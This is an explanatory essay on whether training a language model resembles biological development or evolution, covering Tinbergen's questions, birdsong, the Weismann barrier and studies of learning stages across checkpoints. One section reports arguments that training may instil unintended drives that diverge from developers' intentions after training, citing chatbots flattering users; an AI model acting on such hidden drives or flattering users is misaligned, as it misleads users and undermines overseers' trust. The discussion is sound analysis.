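# Why the distinction between development and evolution breaks down for trained AI models

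## What do development and evolution mean in biology, and how is a language model trained?

Biologists use two kinds of history, development and evolution, to explain why an animal is the way it is. Development, or ontogeny, is change within one individual over its lifetime, including growth and learning. Evolution, or phylogeny, is change in the inherited traits of a population across generations. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting how a passage continues. The history that explains what it can do is nearly all one long computation, called training. Some researchers have described training as the model's development, some as its evolution, and some as a bit of each.

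The word "evolution", from the Latin *evolutio*, the unrolling of a scroll, first referred in biology to development. The National Center for Science Education's *Defining Evolution* (2001) traces this use to people studying embryos, from 1669 onwards. Naturalists applied the word to species only in the early nineteenth century, when many who believed that species change thought they pass through a fixed series of stages, as an embryo does. Darwin's theory has no such series, and modern biologists keep the two meanings apart. In a 1986 textbook quoted by the National Center for Science Education, Douglas Futuyma excludes an individual's development, or ontogeny, from evolution, writing that "individual organisms do not evolve".

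### Four questions about one behaviour

In 1963 the Dutch ethologist Niko Tinbergen split the question of why an animal behaves as it does into four questions. He named them causation, ontogeny, evolution and survival value (Nesse 2018, *Tinbergen's four questions*). Today they are usually called mechanism, development, evolutionary history and function. Birdsong is often used to teach them because biologists know a good deal about the answers to all four.

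The question of mechanism is what makes a bird sing at a given moment. Macmillan's *Tinbergen's Questions*, a textbook chapter, points to hormones, whose levels change with the length of the day, and to the syrinx, the bird's singing organ, where passing air makes membranes vibrate. In male zebra finches, a brain region called HVC drives the song. Groups of its neurons fire one after another throughout the song, and cooling the region slows the song down.

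Of the four, development is the best studied in songbirds. *Tutor auditory memory for guiding sensorimotor learning in birdsong* (Yazaki-Sugiyama, 2024) describes how a young male first memorises the song of a tutor, usually his father, and then practises, listening to himself and adjusting his song to match the memory. In zebra finches, the listening and practising stages largely overlap. White-crowned sparrows listen in spring and start to sing in autumn, so experimenters could interfere with each stage separately. Young sparrows that heard adults in spring and then lived alone still developed a normal song. Song learning went wrong in sparrows that never had a tutor and in those that lost their hearing between the two stages, which shows that the birds need both the memory of a tutor's song and the ability to hear themselves.

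The functions of a male's song are to attract mates, mark his territory and help other birds recognise him. The song's evolutionary history is less certain. Complex songs may have evolved from simpler calls that became more stereotyped over many generations, and a song that now attracts mates may at first have served to claim a territory.

All these answers can be correct at once. Nesse arranges them in a two-by-two grid. One division separates explanations that concern the individual (mechanism and development) from explanations that concern how natural selection shaped the trait (function and evolutionary history). The other separates descriptions of a trait as it stands at one time (mechanism and function) from accounts of a sequence of changes (development and evolutionary history). An animal's trait therefore has two histories, and a full explanation needs both.

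The division between the individual's causes and the lineage's causes is a little older than Tinbergen's list. Mayr (1961), a zoologist at Harvard, asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire had started south on the night of 25 August. He gave four causes and called them equally legitimate. The bird eats insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter. It has a genetic constitution, which the screech owl nesting beside it lacks, that makes it respond to the right signals. The days had shortened past the point at which its body becomes ready to migrate. And a cold air mass had come through that day. Mayr called the shortening days and the cold air, acting on the bird's physiology, the proximate causes. The winter famine and the genetic constitution were the ultimate causes, which many thousands of generations of natural selection had built into the bird. (He later preferred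 "evolutionary" to "ultimate".)

He thought biologists had wasted a lot of argument by confusing the two. Earlier writers had explained the growth of a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land. The physiologist Jacques Loeb replied that feeding thyroid gland to even the youngest tadpole, which could not live on land, makes it grow legs. Loeb had given a proximate cause and the earlier writers an ultimate one, so neither explanation refuted the other.

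Mayr classed development as proximate. In his terms, one kind of biologist studies how the genetic program in a fertilised egg produces an animal, and another studies how that program evolved. Learning is part of development, though the program also sets how much there is to learn. Mayr's examples were the cowbird and the goose. A young cowbird grows up in the nest of another species but seeks out other cowbirds once it is independent, although it has never seen one, because it inherits something close to a picture of its own kind. A gosling inherits only a readiness to acquire such a picture, and it accepts as its parent the first moving thing it can follow.

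### What keeps the two histories apart

Four facts about most animals stop development and evolution from running together.

An animal's development starts when an egg is fertilised and ends no later than the animal's death. When a finch dies, the skill it gained by practice is lost, except for what other birds have learned by listening to it. Evolution continues beyond any individual's death because it happens across generations.

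Individuals also belong to populations whose members differ. OpenStax's *Understanding Evolution* explains population change using a result from Peter and Rosemary Grant, who have studied finches in the Galápagos Islands since the 1970s. Some medium ground finches on Daphne Major have wide, deep bills and others have thinner ones. After heavy rain, the large, hard seeds that big-billed birds eat became scarce, while small, soft seeds were plentiful. Small-billed birds survived and bred, and the average bill was smaller in the following years. The average fell because the make-up of the population changed, not because any bird's bill shrank.

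The finches could pass the difference on because bill size is partly genetic, and every animal passes copies of its genes to its young. Variation without a genetic basis is not inherited. OpenStax gives the example of someone who is tall because of good food, whose children do not inherit the extra height. The inherited material is also compact. A chick starts as a single cell and has to build its own body and brain, rather than receiving its parents' finished ones. Development therefore starts over in every generation, while the genome is passed on.

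The last of the four is that what the body learns does not enter the genome. Biologists call this the Weismann barrier, after the late nineteenth-century German biologist August Weismann. Many of his contemporaries believed, as Jean-Baptiste de Lamarck had, that an animal could pass on changes it acquired by using or neglecting parts of its body. Weismann argued that it had no way to do so. As Bline, Le Goff and Allard (2020) explain in *What Is Lost in the Weismann Barrier?*, he supposed that some cell divisions in the embryo copy all the hereditary material and reserve it for the eggs or sperm, while others divide it unequally, so that a muscle cell keeps only the part that makes muscle. On this view, no body cell could reconstruct the whole, so a change in the body could not be passed to offspring.

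Almost all other scientists rejected the material that Weismann described, but they kept his conclusion and restated it, first in terms of germ cells (the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm) and later in terms of genes. Mayr wrote, when biologists had just begun to think of heredity as a code in DNA, that the inheritance of acquired characteristics had become "quite unthinkable". Biologists still dispute how complete the separation is. Bline and colleagues would abandon the idea of a barrier, partly because a male mouse's diet can alter small RNA molecules in his sperm that affect his young.

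Birdsong is a good test of the barrier because sons learn their fathers' songs by listening. Months of practice change a zebra finch's brain, but his sperm carry no record of the song, and a son who never hears a tutor sings badly. A bird raised in isolation sings a more variable song than normal, with long syllables that it often repeats. Young zebra finches can copy a tutor very accurately, but when the tutor was raised in isolation, according to *Atypical birdsong and artificial languages provide insights*, his pupils shift the odd features back towards the normal song of the species. So a finch inherits a tendency towards certain kinds of song and learns a particular song from its tutor, and an experimenter can separate the two influences by removing the tutor.

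### How a language model is trained

A language model is a neural network, which is a long series of simple arithmetic operations whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Large models have billions of weights, and the largest have more than a trillion. Engineers decide how the operations connect, which is called the model's architecture, and this normally stays fixed while training sets the weights.

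Software first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Before training, the model's weights are random, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens it gives each one a probability of roughly one in 50,000 and produces gibberish. A random-number generator draws each starting weight, usually from a narrow range around zero. The generator starts from a number called the seed, which determines the weights, so a different seed gives different starting weights.

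To improve the forecasts, the training program needs a measure of how bad they are. This is the loss. For a single token it is

loss = −log(probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next)

where the logarithm is the natural one. The untrained model's loss is about 10.8. If the model gives the right token an even chance, the loss is about 0.7, and it would be zero if the model were certain and correct. The program averages the loss over a batch of text, which in a large run may hold millions of tokens.

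It then works out, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly and all the others stayed where they were. That slope is the gradient for the weight. A method called backpropagation finds the slopes for all the weights in one pass, working backwards from the loss through the series of operations. Every weight then changes by the same rule:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

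The learning rate is a small number that engineers choose to control the size of the step. If a weight is 0.80, its gradient is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the weight becomes 0.78. If the gradient were −2, the weight would become 0.82. Either change lowers the loss if the step is small enough. The program then repeats the cycle with the new weights and the next batch of text, a procedure called gradient descent. Laboratories use more elaborate versions of this basic procedure, most of which adjust the step for each weight based on its recent gradients.

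Pretraining is the first and longest phase. The model now commonly trains on many trillions of tokens of web pages, books and computer code, and the training cycle may repeat hundreds of thousands of times or more over weeks or months. The weights come to encode things like the rules of grammar and the capital of Peru, without anyone entering them by hand, because encoding them makes the next token easier to predict.

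A pretrained model continues text, and that is a different thing from answering a question helpfully. Developers therefore go on to fine-tuning, a name that covers any later training that changes the weights. One method is to train on examples. People, or other models, write good responses to sample requests, and the model learns to predict those responses with the same loss and the same update rule as before, on far less text. The other main method is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and each answer receives a score. The score may come from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests, or from a second model that developers have trained on people's preferences between answers. In the simplest version, the loss for an answer is

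loss = −(score − average score) × log(probability that the model gave to its answer)

so that a step down the gradient makes better-than-average answers more likely and worse ones less likely. The data differ a great deal from pretraining, since the model now produces the text that it trains on. The weights that move are the same ones.

A model can also adapt without any change in its weights, which is called in-context learning. Suppose a user types three English words with their translations in an invented language, explains how that language forms plurals, and asks for the plural of one of the three. A capable model will usually answer correctly, though the language never appeared in its training. The new information is in the prompt and in the intermediate results the model computes from it, so a new conversation starts without it. It can affect the weights only if a developer saves the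 conversation and uses it as training text.

During a training run, the program periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Engineers go back to a checkpoint when a run fails, compare early checkpoints with late ones to see when an ability appeared, and start several different fine-tunings from the same checkpoint. A company that offers a model to the public runs many identical copies of one checkpoint at the same time. If engineers repeat the whole run with the same corpus and architecture but a new random seed, they usually get about the same loss and quite different weights.

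It is hard to tell which of the four facts about animals have counterparts in a single training run. A run starts from random weights and ends when engineers stop it, but the last checkpoint can be stored for years and then trained further, so it isn't clear whether anything was born or died. Gradient descent updates one set of weights at a time, which looks like an individual without a population, unless the checkpoints count as a population, or the runs that would have started from other seeds. It is also unclear what corresponds to the genome. The architecture exists before any learning and isn't changed by it, like an inherited plan, but a fine-tuned model mostly inherits its predecessor's weights, which contain what the predecessor learned.

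## Which of the two have researchers taken training to be?

Researchers have described the training of a neural network as an upbringing, the growth of an embryo, an evolutionary history, or selective breeding. They mostly agree about what the computation does, but disagree about which feature it must share with development or evolution to be called either one.

### Training as development

In *Machine behaviour*, Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) proposed studying AI systems as ethologists study animals, and asked Tinbergen's four questions about them. They classed as development whatever shapes how a particular machine acquires its behaviour: the engineer's choice of architecture and learning rate, the training data, and the machine's own experience. Their example of experience is a trading program that picks up odd short-term strategies from how the market responded to its earlier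 trades. Pretraining a language model is therefore development in their scheme.

In the same scheme, evolution takes place between machines. Developers reuse algorithms, code and designs in new products, so old choices persist. Early decisions about microprocessors, for example, still influence computing. A trading strategy spreads when its programmers change employers or when a rival works out how it operates, while a patent can stop a technique from spreading. Rahwan and colleagues note that this inheritance is looser than that of most animals, which inherit from two parents in a single event. Some writers go further and hold that only whole models evolve.

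Software updates count as both development and evolution. An upgrade that changes a machine's behaviour after its release is development, but Rahwan and colleagues also describe an update that carries one driverless car's improvement to millions of others as a mutation spreading. The two descriptions are compatible, because the update changes each car's behaviour and also spreads through the fleet. Animal populations don't change this way, because a mutation passes to new animals at conception and can't spread to those already alive.

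Some researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal structure, also call training development. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) describe a young branch of the field, developmental interpretability, that draws its conclusions from the training process. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the subject the "ontogeny" of model behaviour and expresses the hope that researchers will learn to spot the precursors of unsafe behaviour during training. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) takes the comparison furthest, mapping patterns in a model's responses over the course of training and describing the resulting shape in anatomical terms, with a front and a rear, a back and a belly, and a "spacing fin" involved in counting spaces. Models that started from different random seeds developed in much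 the same way, as embryos of one species do.

Both papers also use "evolution" for changes during a training run, but only in the everyday sense of gradual change. Some of the apparent disagreement in the literature comes from this loose usage, not from differences in theory.

Psychologists who use language models to study learning have borrowed from child and animal development too. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) recommends "controlled rearing", a method from experiments in which researchers control what newborn chicks see. For language models, this means training them on carefully chosen corpora to find out which kinds of text an ability depends on. The guide adds that training and human development run on very different timescales and by different mechanisms.

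*On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) is more cautious about comparing a model's checkpoints with a child's stages. Children and models differ in how much they take in, through which senses and in what order, so a similar sequence of abilities could be a coincidence. Better evidence would come from altering the training data or its order and checking whether the sequence changes as a theory of development predicts.

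### Training as evolution

Naomi Saphra also studies checkpoints, but she compares training to evolution. Her 2023 essay in The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*, criticises researchers who explain a network by examining only its final state. For centuries, Europeans believed that a bird with a cuckoo's egg in its nest was graciously hosting a guest. The evolution of the cuckoo's habits shows that the bird is being tricked. Saphra thinks an appealing explanation of a finished network can be wrong in the same way. A structure inside the network may be a leftover from an earlier stage, like the human tailbone. It may also be a side effect of training that was never useful, or something that had to exist before a later ability could form, as sensitivity to light had to come before the eye.

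She gave an example in a September 2025 interview with Quanta Magazine, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*. In networks that classify images, some artificial neurons respond strongly to only one class, such as cats. When experimenters stopped such neurons from forming during training, the network's performance improved, though a researcher who saw only the finished network would suppose they were necessary.

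The geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky wrote that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution. Saphra adapts this to "Nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent". ("Stochastic" refers to the random choice of a batch of data for each step.) She writes that training is "not literally biological evolution", and her argument depends only on a trained network keeping traces of its past. Development leaves traces too, such as the navel, just as evolution left humans with a tailbone.

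Saphra's own research shows why the difference can matter. Her co-authors had repeatedly trained text classifiers with different seeds and found that the resulting models fell into clusters that handled new examples differently. One cluster might have been a distinct kind of model, or it might have contained slow runs that would later join the other. Similarly, a naturalist who finds two forms of a beetle may have two varieties or a juvenile and an adult. Saphra's team looked at several checkpoints and found that models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, although some other models did cross to the better cluster. Following individual runs over time therefore showed that the clusters were real alternatives.

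*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) uses an analogy with evolution to predict where language models will have trouble. The mammalian body plan evolved for life on four legs, so walking on two causes problems for humans. The paper predicts similar problems when people use a language model for anything other than next-word prediction, the task that takes up most of the model's training.

Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, compares gradient descent to human evolution and in-context learning to human learning. He begins with how training differs from human learning. A model is trained first and used afterwards, while people learn as they go. Pretraining uses several orders of magnitude more text than a person ever sees. People can pick up a skill from an explanation or a few examples, but fine-tuning needs a large dataset, and reinforcement learning needs a vast amount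 of trial and error. Training a network on one skill can also ruin its performance on another (catastrophic forgetting), whereas human skills fade slowly.

Buckman thinks these differences come from comparing the wrong things, though some people take them as proof that neural networks are on the wrong track. Evolution was also slow. It drew on an immense amount of ancestral experience and sometimes lost old abilities, such as breathing under water. In-context learning is much closer to how a person learns. The model takes in a stream of new material, uses modest computing power, and can do something new straight away.

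Buckman adds a mathematical reason. Natural selection changes the average traits of a population in the direction that raises fitness most steeply, under assumptions that typically include very small mutations that are equally likely in every direction. Suppose that the members of a population are scattered evenly around a point on a hillside, where height stands for fitness. Those slightly uphill leave more offspring, so the average of the next generation lies a little further up the slope. Backpropagation calculates the direction of the slope without needing offspring, and Buckman regards it as a vastly more efficient way to make the same move.

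Buckman also gives a counterexample. Large models have more weights than human DNA has letters, and a model at the start of a conversation, which he counts as its "birth", is far more capable than a newborn. Engineers may therefore be packing more into the weights than evolution packed into the genome. A reader replied that comparing the two sizes shows little, because networks have so many weights for computational convenience and the part that matters is probably much smaller. Buckman calls the mapping imperfect and expects something better to replace it.

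### Pretraining as a substitute for evolution

Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, accepts half of this comparison. In Patel's October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he pointed out that a zebra foal runs after its mother within minutes of birth, too soon to have learned how. Evolution had already built the ability in. Pretraining likewise gives a model a great deal to start from before reinforcement learning begins, so Karpathy calls pretraining "crappy evolution", the version that engineers can carry out.

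Karpathy doesn't think the training process itself is evolution. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate documents people have written, and zebras didn't evolve that way. He concludes that developers are making "ghosts" instead of animals, and that engineers should be careful about reasoning from one to the other.

Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, objected that pretraining, unlike evolution, puts knowledge directly into the weights. The genome is far too small to specify every connection in a brain, so it must hold something more like a method for learning during life. Patel put the genome at three gigabytes, but its three billion DNA letters, at two bits each, come to about 750 megabytes. The smaller figure strengthens his argument, since a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights takes up 140 gigabytes, nearly 190 times as much.

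Karpathy agreed in part. He thinks pretraining both fills the network with facts and builds the internal machinery for solving problems and learning from a prompt, and that only the machinery resembles what Patel thinks evolution provides. He suspects that the facts get in the way, and would like to remove many of them and keep what he calls the "cognitive core".

Patel also suggested, much as Buckman does, that in-context learning is to pretraining what a person's learning is to evolution, and that it works by some process other than gradient descent. Karpathy wasn't sure about the second claim. He recalled that researchers had found steps resembling gradient descent inside networks that learned to fit a straight line to pairs of numbers in the prompt. If large language models do something similar, the same mathematics describes both halves of Buckman's mapping.

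In *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, a question on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous CuriousApe11 (2023) reached the opposite mapping by comparing what each process alters. They observed that natural selection shaped the brain's architecture, its starting state and the rules by which its connections change with experience. In AI, engineers choose all of these, and gradient descent is the rule they chose for changing the connections. Gradient descent would then correspond to the learning rule in an animal's brain. Quintin Pope also argues, in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, that evolution worked on the learning process through the genome.

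Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that CuriousApe11 was basically right, arguing that evolution mostly produces an algorithm for learning within a lifetime. He noted that another school, which he said includes the psychologist Steven Pinker, gives such learning a much smaller role. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, places pretraining somewhere between evolution and learning.

### Natural selection or selective breeding?

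Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare training to natural selection as part of their argument that advanced AI will be dangerous. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, begins with the example of squirrels. Squirrels that hid nuts were more likely to survive the winter, so natural selection gave squirrels an urge to hide nuts. They don't understand winter, and they don't hide nuts in order to pass on their genes. Similarly, a liking for sugar led our ancestors to nutritious food, but it now leads people to food that harms them.

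Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI developers are in the same position as natural selection. On this view, developers reward outward behaviour without knowing what produces it, so they should expect a model to acquire drives that match their intentions during training and depart from them later. One of their examples is that chatbots tend to flatter users. They also mention a simpler explanation for the flattery, which is that people approved of flattering answers and training reinforced what people approved of. In that case, the developers set the wrong target, and the models may have learned to meet it.

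Yudkowsky and Soares also stress how different the two processes are. According to *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, natural selection could add only a handful of bits of information to the human genome in each generation, and had to build a whole brain from that small store. Gradient descent adjusts every weight directly for each batch of text. Because of this difference, they argue, we can't infer that AIs will come to care about honesty and friendship just because humans did. They suggest that humans came to care about these things partly because genes had no room for a complete guide to lying, and making people who really were good friends was a simple way to make people who looked like good friends. A network has room for an enormous number of separate patterns, so it could learn to imitate friendship without that shortcut. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore predict that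 training will resemble evolution in producing unintended drives, but that kindness won't be among them because the two processes differ.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, who also works on making AI systems do what their developers intend, had already objected to Yudkowsky's use of natural selection. He calls it a relatively weak analogy, mainly because people can shape training deliberately, and considers animal breeding a better one. He imagines breeders selecting humans for friendliness and "corrigibility", a willingness to accept correction. He thinks the resulting people would quite likely be friendly and corrigible across the full range of current human behaviour. If the friendliest and cleverest of them carefully continued the programme, he thinks it might not fail until people's abilities were far beyond those of humans today.

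Dogs lend this some support, since breeders turned wolves into animals that mostly get on with people. But breeders who wanted flat-faced pugs also got dogs with breathing problems. And a dog breeder starts with a social mammal whose traits are largely familiar, whereas pretraining starts with random numbers.

### Different tests give different answers

The table sets out these positions with the property that each relies on.

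| Author | What corresponds to what | Property relied on | Conclusion drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahwan and colleagues | Exposure to training data is development; reuse of algorithms, code and designs is evolution | Persistence of one individual | A full account of a machine's behaviour needs both histories |
| *Embryology of a Language Model* | A training run is the growth of an embryo | Persistence of one individual; similar growth from different seeds | Watching structures form can reveal unknown ones |
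| Saphra | A training run is like an evolutionary history | Traces of the past in the present structure | Study checkpoints as well as the final model |
| *Embers of Autoregression* | The pretraining task is like the way of life a body evolved for | The original task and the length of that phase | Expect trouble on tasks unlike next-word prediction |
| Buckman | Gradient descent is evolution; in-context learning is learning | Speed, data volume, mathematical form | Human learning should be compared with in-context learning |
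| Karpathy | Pretraining is a poor substitute for evolution | Source of starting knowledge | Models are "ghosts", and analogies with animals need care |
| Patel | Evolution finds a way of learning; pretraining also supplies knowledge | Source of starting knowledge; size of the genome | The comparison fails where knowledge is concerned |
| CuriousApe11 | Gradient descent is the brain's learning rule; natural selection is what designed that rule | What each process alters | The simplicity of natural selection doesn't show that gradient descent is enough |
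| Yudkowsky and Soares | Developers using gradient descent are in the role of natural selection | Blind adjustment of inner parts to fit outward behaviour | Models will acquire unintended drives, so developers should stop |
| Christiano | Training is selective breeding | Deliberate choice of what to reward | Intended traits may last well beyond present abilities |

Many of these researchers could agree on the facts and still label training differently. In the pretraining of a single model, one set of weights persists from the first step to the last, which makes the run development by Rahwan and colleagues' test. But the model trains on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime, which makes the run evolution by Buckman's test. Speed supports either label, depending on the comparison. A run of a few months is shorter than a childhood but much longer than the seconds a model needs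 to take in a prompt.

Mathematical form is a weak test because many processes pass it. Another reply to CuriousApe11 proposed the bacterium *E. coli* as the best biological counterpart of gradient descent. The cell swims fairly straight when it meets more of what attracts it, and otherwise tumbles at random. On average this takes it up the gradient towards food, although the bacterium is neither evolving nor developing.

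The knowledge a model gains in training can accurately be described as inherited or acquired, depending on when the model's life is taken to begin. Buckman takes it to begin at the start of a conversation, so everything in the weights is inherited. Rahwan and colleagues follow a machine from its design through training and into use, so they treat the same knowledge as acquired.

Some of these disagreements would remain even if everyone used the same terms. Yudkowsky and Christiano could both call training selective breeding and still disagree about whether traits that developers select for will last in a system much more capable than the ones they tested. Evidence on that question can come from experiments on trained models, but not from the choice of analogy. Patel's dispute with Karpathy depends partly on biology. If evolution gave animals little more than a way of learning, a pretrained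 model starts with something no animal inherited. If evolution also gave them many specific abilities, as the zebra foal suggests, the starting points of animals and pretrained models are closer than Patel supposes.

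## In what respects is gradient descent development?

One reason to call a training run development is that the same network persists throughout, just as a finch that sings well is the same bird that once practised badly. Gradient descent makes a very large number of small changes to the network's weights and never swaps the network for a better one. Each change also depends on the earlier ones, because it starts from the weights they left.

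Both of these points follow from the update rule. Supporters of the comparison also claim that networks pass through stages in a regular order. This claim needs evidence, which researchers have gathered by comparing checkpoints.

### Stages in pretraining

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained 18 small models, using six random seeds for each of three architectures. The architectures were the transformer, which most language models use, and Mamba and RWKV, which carry a running summary of the text forward instead of looking back over all of it. The researchers saved 73 checkpoints from each run, 1,314 in all, and added public models with between 14 million and 12 billion weights.

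They then measured how well three simple rules explained the probability that a checkpoint gave to a word: the word's overall frequency, how often it follows the four words before it, and how close its meaning is to the rest of the passage. In the first phase of training, the predictions follow word frequency more and more closely. In the second, frequency matters less and the four preceding words matter more. In the third, the balance stabilizes. Every model went through the phases in this order, though at different times. At the height of the first phase, the rules explained 86% to 98% of the variation in the predictions, depending on the model. The share later fell, but it stayed above half even in the largest models.

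The 18 new models' predictions correlated at 0.93 or higher from step 80 on, across seeds and even across architectures. These models had at most 169 million weights and trained for only 4,000 steps, so the agreement between architectures might not hold in larger models or later in training.

Models also learn specific skills in a fairly regular order. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked how well models from four families performed 91 short tasks during pretraining. Some tasks were simple, such as turning "run" into "running", and others chained simple ones together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". The researchers ranked the tasks for each model by when it first reached 80% accuracy. Models learned copying first and multi-step arithmetic late. Across 45 pairs of models, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean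 an identical order.

The order is less strict than that average suggests. When the team measured progress against each model's own best score instead of a fixed accuracy, the agreement dropped substantially. A chained task appeared no earlier than its parts in 54 of 76 cases, but in three cases it appeared before both, so a skill that looks like a prerequisite to the test's designer isn't always one for the network.

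*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) tested whether a network's sequence of stages simply reflects the order in which it meets its texts. It kept the architecture and the source of the data fixed and changed only the order. The runs went through the same phases but spent different lengths of time in each. What a network gains from a text also depends on how far training has gone, much as a child who can't yet count gets little from a lesson in algebra. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that scientific and technical texts contributed less to the Pythia models, a family released with its checkpoints for research, between steps 1,000 and 10,000 than between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

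### Structures inside the network

Developmental interpretability, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it, studies which stages come before a mechanism forms. This requires researchers to follow the same mechanism from one checkpoint to the next.

*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tracks how features change during training. Features are patterns of internal activity that respond to something recognisable, such as plural nouns. The team took 32 snapshots of each of two Pythia models, one with 160 million weights and one with 6.9 billion. For each model, they trained another network to describe all the snapshots using a single list of features. Each feature had a separate strength in every snapshot, which showed when it appeared and whether it lasted.

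For roughly the first 1,000 of 143,000 steps, the loss fell quickly although few features were forming. The models were mostly learning how common each token is and which tokens follow which. Most features began to form after that, and the majority lasted for more than 60% of the snapshots. Features that respond to the previous token mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help a model continue a sequence it has already seen in the passage, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. For example, if "Mrs Dalloway" has appeared once, they help the model predict "Dalloway" after the next "Mrs".

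This order has a mechanical reason. In a transformer, attention heads carry information from one token to another. One head has to mark each token with the token that came before it, and a head in a later layer uses those marks to find what followed the current token the last time it appeared. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* recounts a study of 34 transformers in which every model with more than one layer abruptly became better at using its context at about the time these pairs of heads formed. The later head can't do its job without the earlier one, so the second stage depends on the first rather than merely following it.

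The evidence that complex features generally come after simple ones is weaker. Ge and colleagues had another language model score 100 features for complexity from 1 to 5, and the scores correlated at only 0.31 with when each feature peaked. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) offers some support for the idea that later abilities depend on early structures. It describes a "scaffold" of features in Pythia that researchers can identify early and whose removal does damage, though the evidence is correlational and comes from models trained on one corpus.

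*Embryology of a Language Model* follows a much smaller network, with 3 million weights and two layers of eight attention heads. For each head, the researchers estimated whether small changes that harm the model's predictions in general also harm its prediction of a particular token. This gave 16 numbers, one per head, for each token in its context. A plotting program placed tokens with similar numbers close together, which produced the map's long, thin body.

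The body thickened between steps 9,000 and 17,500, when the tokens that complete a repeated sequence moved away from the others and became its belly. Earlier work on the same model had shown that the induction heads form at about this time, so the map showed a change researchers already knew about. The spacing fin, a new discovery, began as a cluster of space tokens that broke off from the body and later rejoined it.

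The body looked much the same for all four seeds, but the job each head did varied by chance from seed to seed. The anatomy is a map of tokens rather than of the network's parts, and reducing 16 dimensions to two distorts distances. The fin is probably prominent partly because the software that split the text left many spaces as separate tokens. Model size is less of a concern since a follow-up paper. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) used the same kind of measurement to find 510 interpretable clusters of tokens in a model with 14 million weights, and the clusters remained intact in models with up to 1.4 billion.

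### Stages that some models never reach

A healthy animal normally goes through all the stages of its species, but whether a language model reaches a late stage depends on its size and how much text it trains on.

*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) looks for the point at which models begin to pass the false-belief test, which psychologists have given to children since the 1980s. In one of its 192 passages, David stores some wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is out. The passage ends with "David thinks the wine is in the", and the model passes if it assigns a higher probability to "garage" than to "fridge". In other versions, David watches her move it, so the right answer is "fridge".

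The Pythia models, trained on about 300 billion tokens, stayed at chance at every size. So did the smallest OLMo 2 model, with 1 billion weights, although it had trained on 4 trillion tokens. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion weights improved, and only towards the end of the main stage of pretraining. Models learned earlier to say where the object was at the start and end of the story, and they did this more accurately.

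This order makes sense if a model has to track facts before it can track beliefs about them. Other results make that explanation less convincing. The largest model could not reliably name the person who had first put the object away, which it should need to do for the test. It also relied on the word "thinks". Averaged over pretraining, it chose correctly in 67.5% of the false-belief passages that contained the word, but in only 29.5% of those that said David "goes to get the wine from the". When David had watched the move, the word made the model more likely to wrongly choose the old location. The model may have learned several separate habits that happen to produce right answers, in which case the later skill need not have built on the earlier one.

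Another study of OLMo 2, *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026), found a similar difference between model sizes. On questions that compare two things, every model first relied on how frequent their names were, then on their position in the question. The models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights never moved beyond using position. The model with 13 billion weights switched to a correct method after about 1 trillion tokens, and the one with 32 billion weights did so after about 400 billion tokens.

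Models of different sizes are different designs, so comparing them is more like comparing species than following one individual. An axolotl still develops, even though it keeps the gills that most salamanders lose as they grow up. Likewise, a small model that stays at the position shortcut has gone through a shorter version of the same sequence.

### Critical periods

Some learning in animals depends on age. A kitten deprived of sight in one eye keeps poor vision in that eye, while the same loss in an adult cat does little harm. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for a similar effect in networks that classify small photographs. They blurred every image at the start of training, then switched to sharp images for another 160 passes through the data, so that each network had as much training on sharp images as one that had never seen blur.

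Networks that trained on blurred images beyond the first 40 to 60 passes through the data never caught up with networks trained on sharp images, and they made up to three times as many errors. Temporary blur did the most harm during the early period of rapid learning. Turning the images upside down did no lasting damage. The researchers concluded that critical periods can arise from the way a system processes information, without the biochemical changes that control them in animals.

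In later work, researchers still found it difficult to identify when in a training run critical periods occur, as *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) notes. Language models also don't show the best-known human example. People who start a second language after childhood usually learn it less well, while adults who stop using their first language seldom lose it entirely. In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2024), Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues trained models on pairs of languages and varied when they introduced the second one. Models introduced to the second language late learned it as well as, or better than, models trained on both from the start. They also forgot the first language if training on it stopped.

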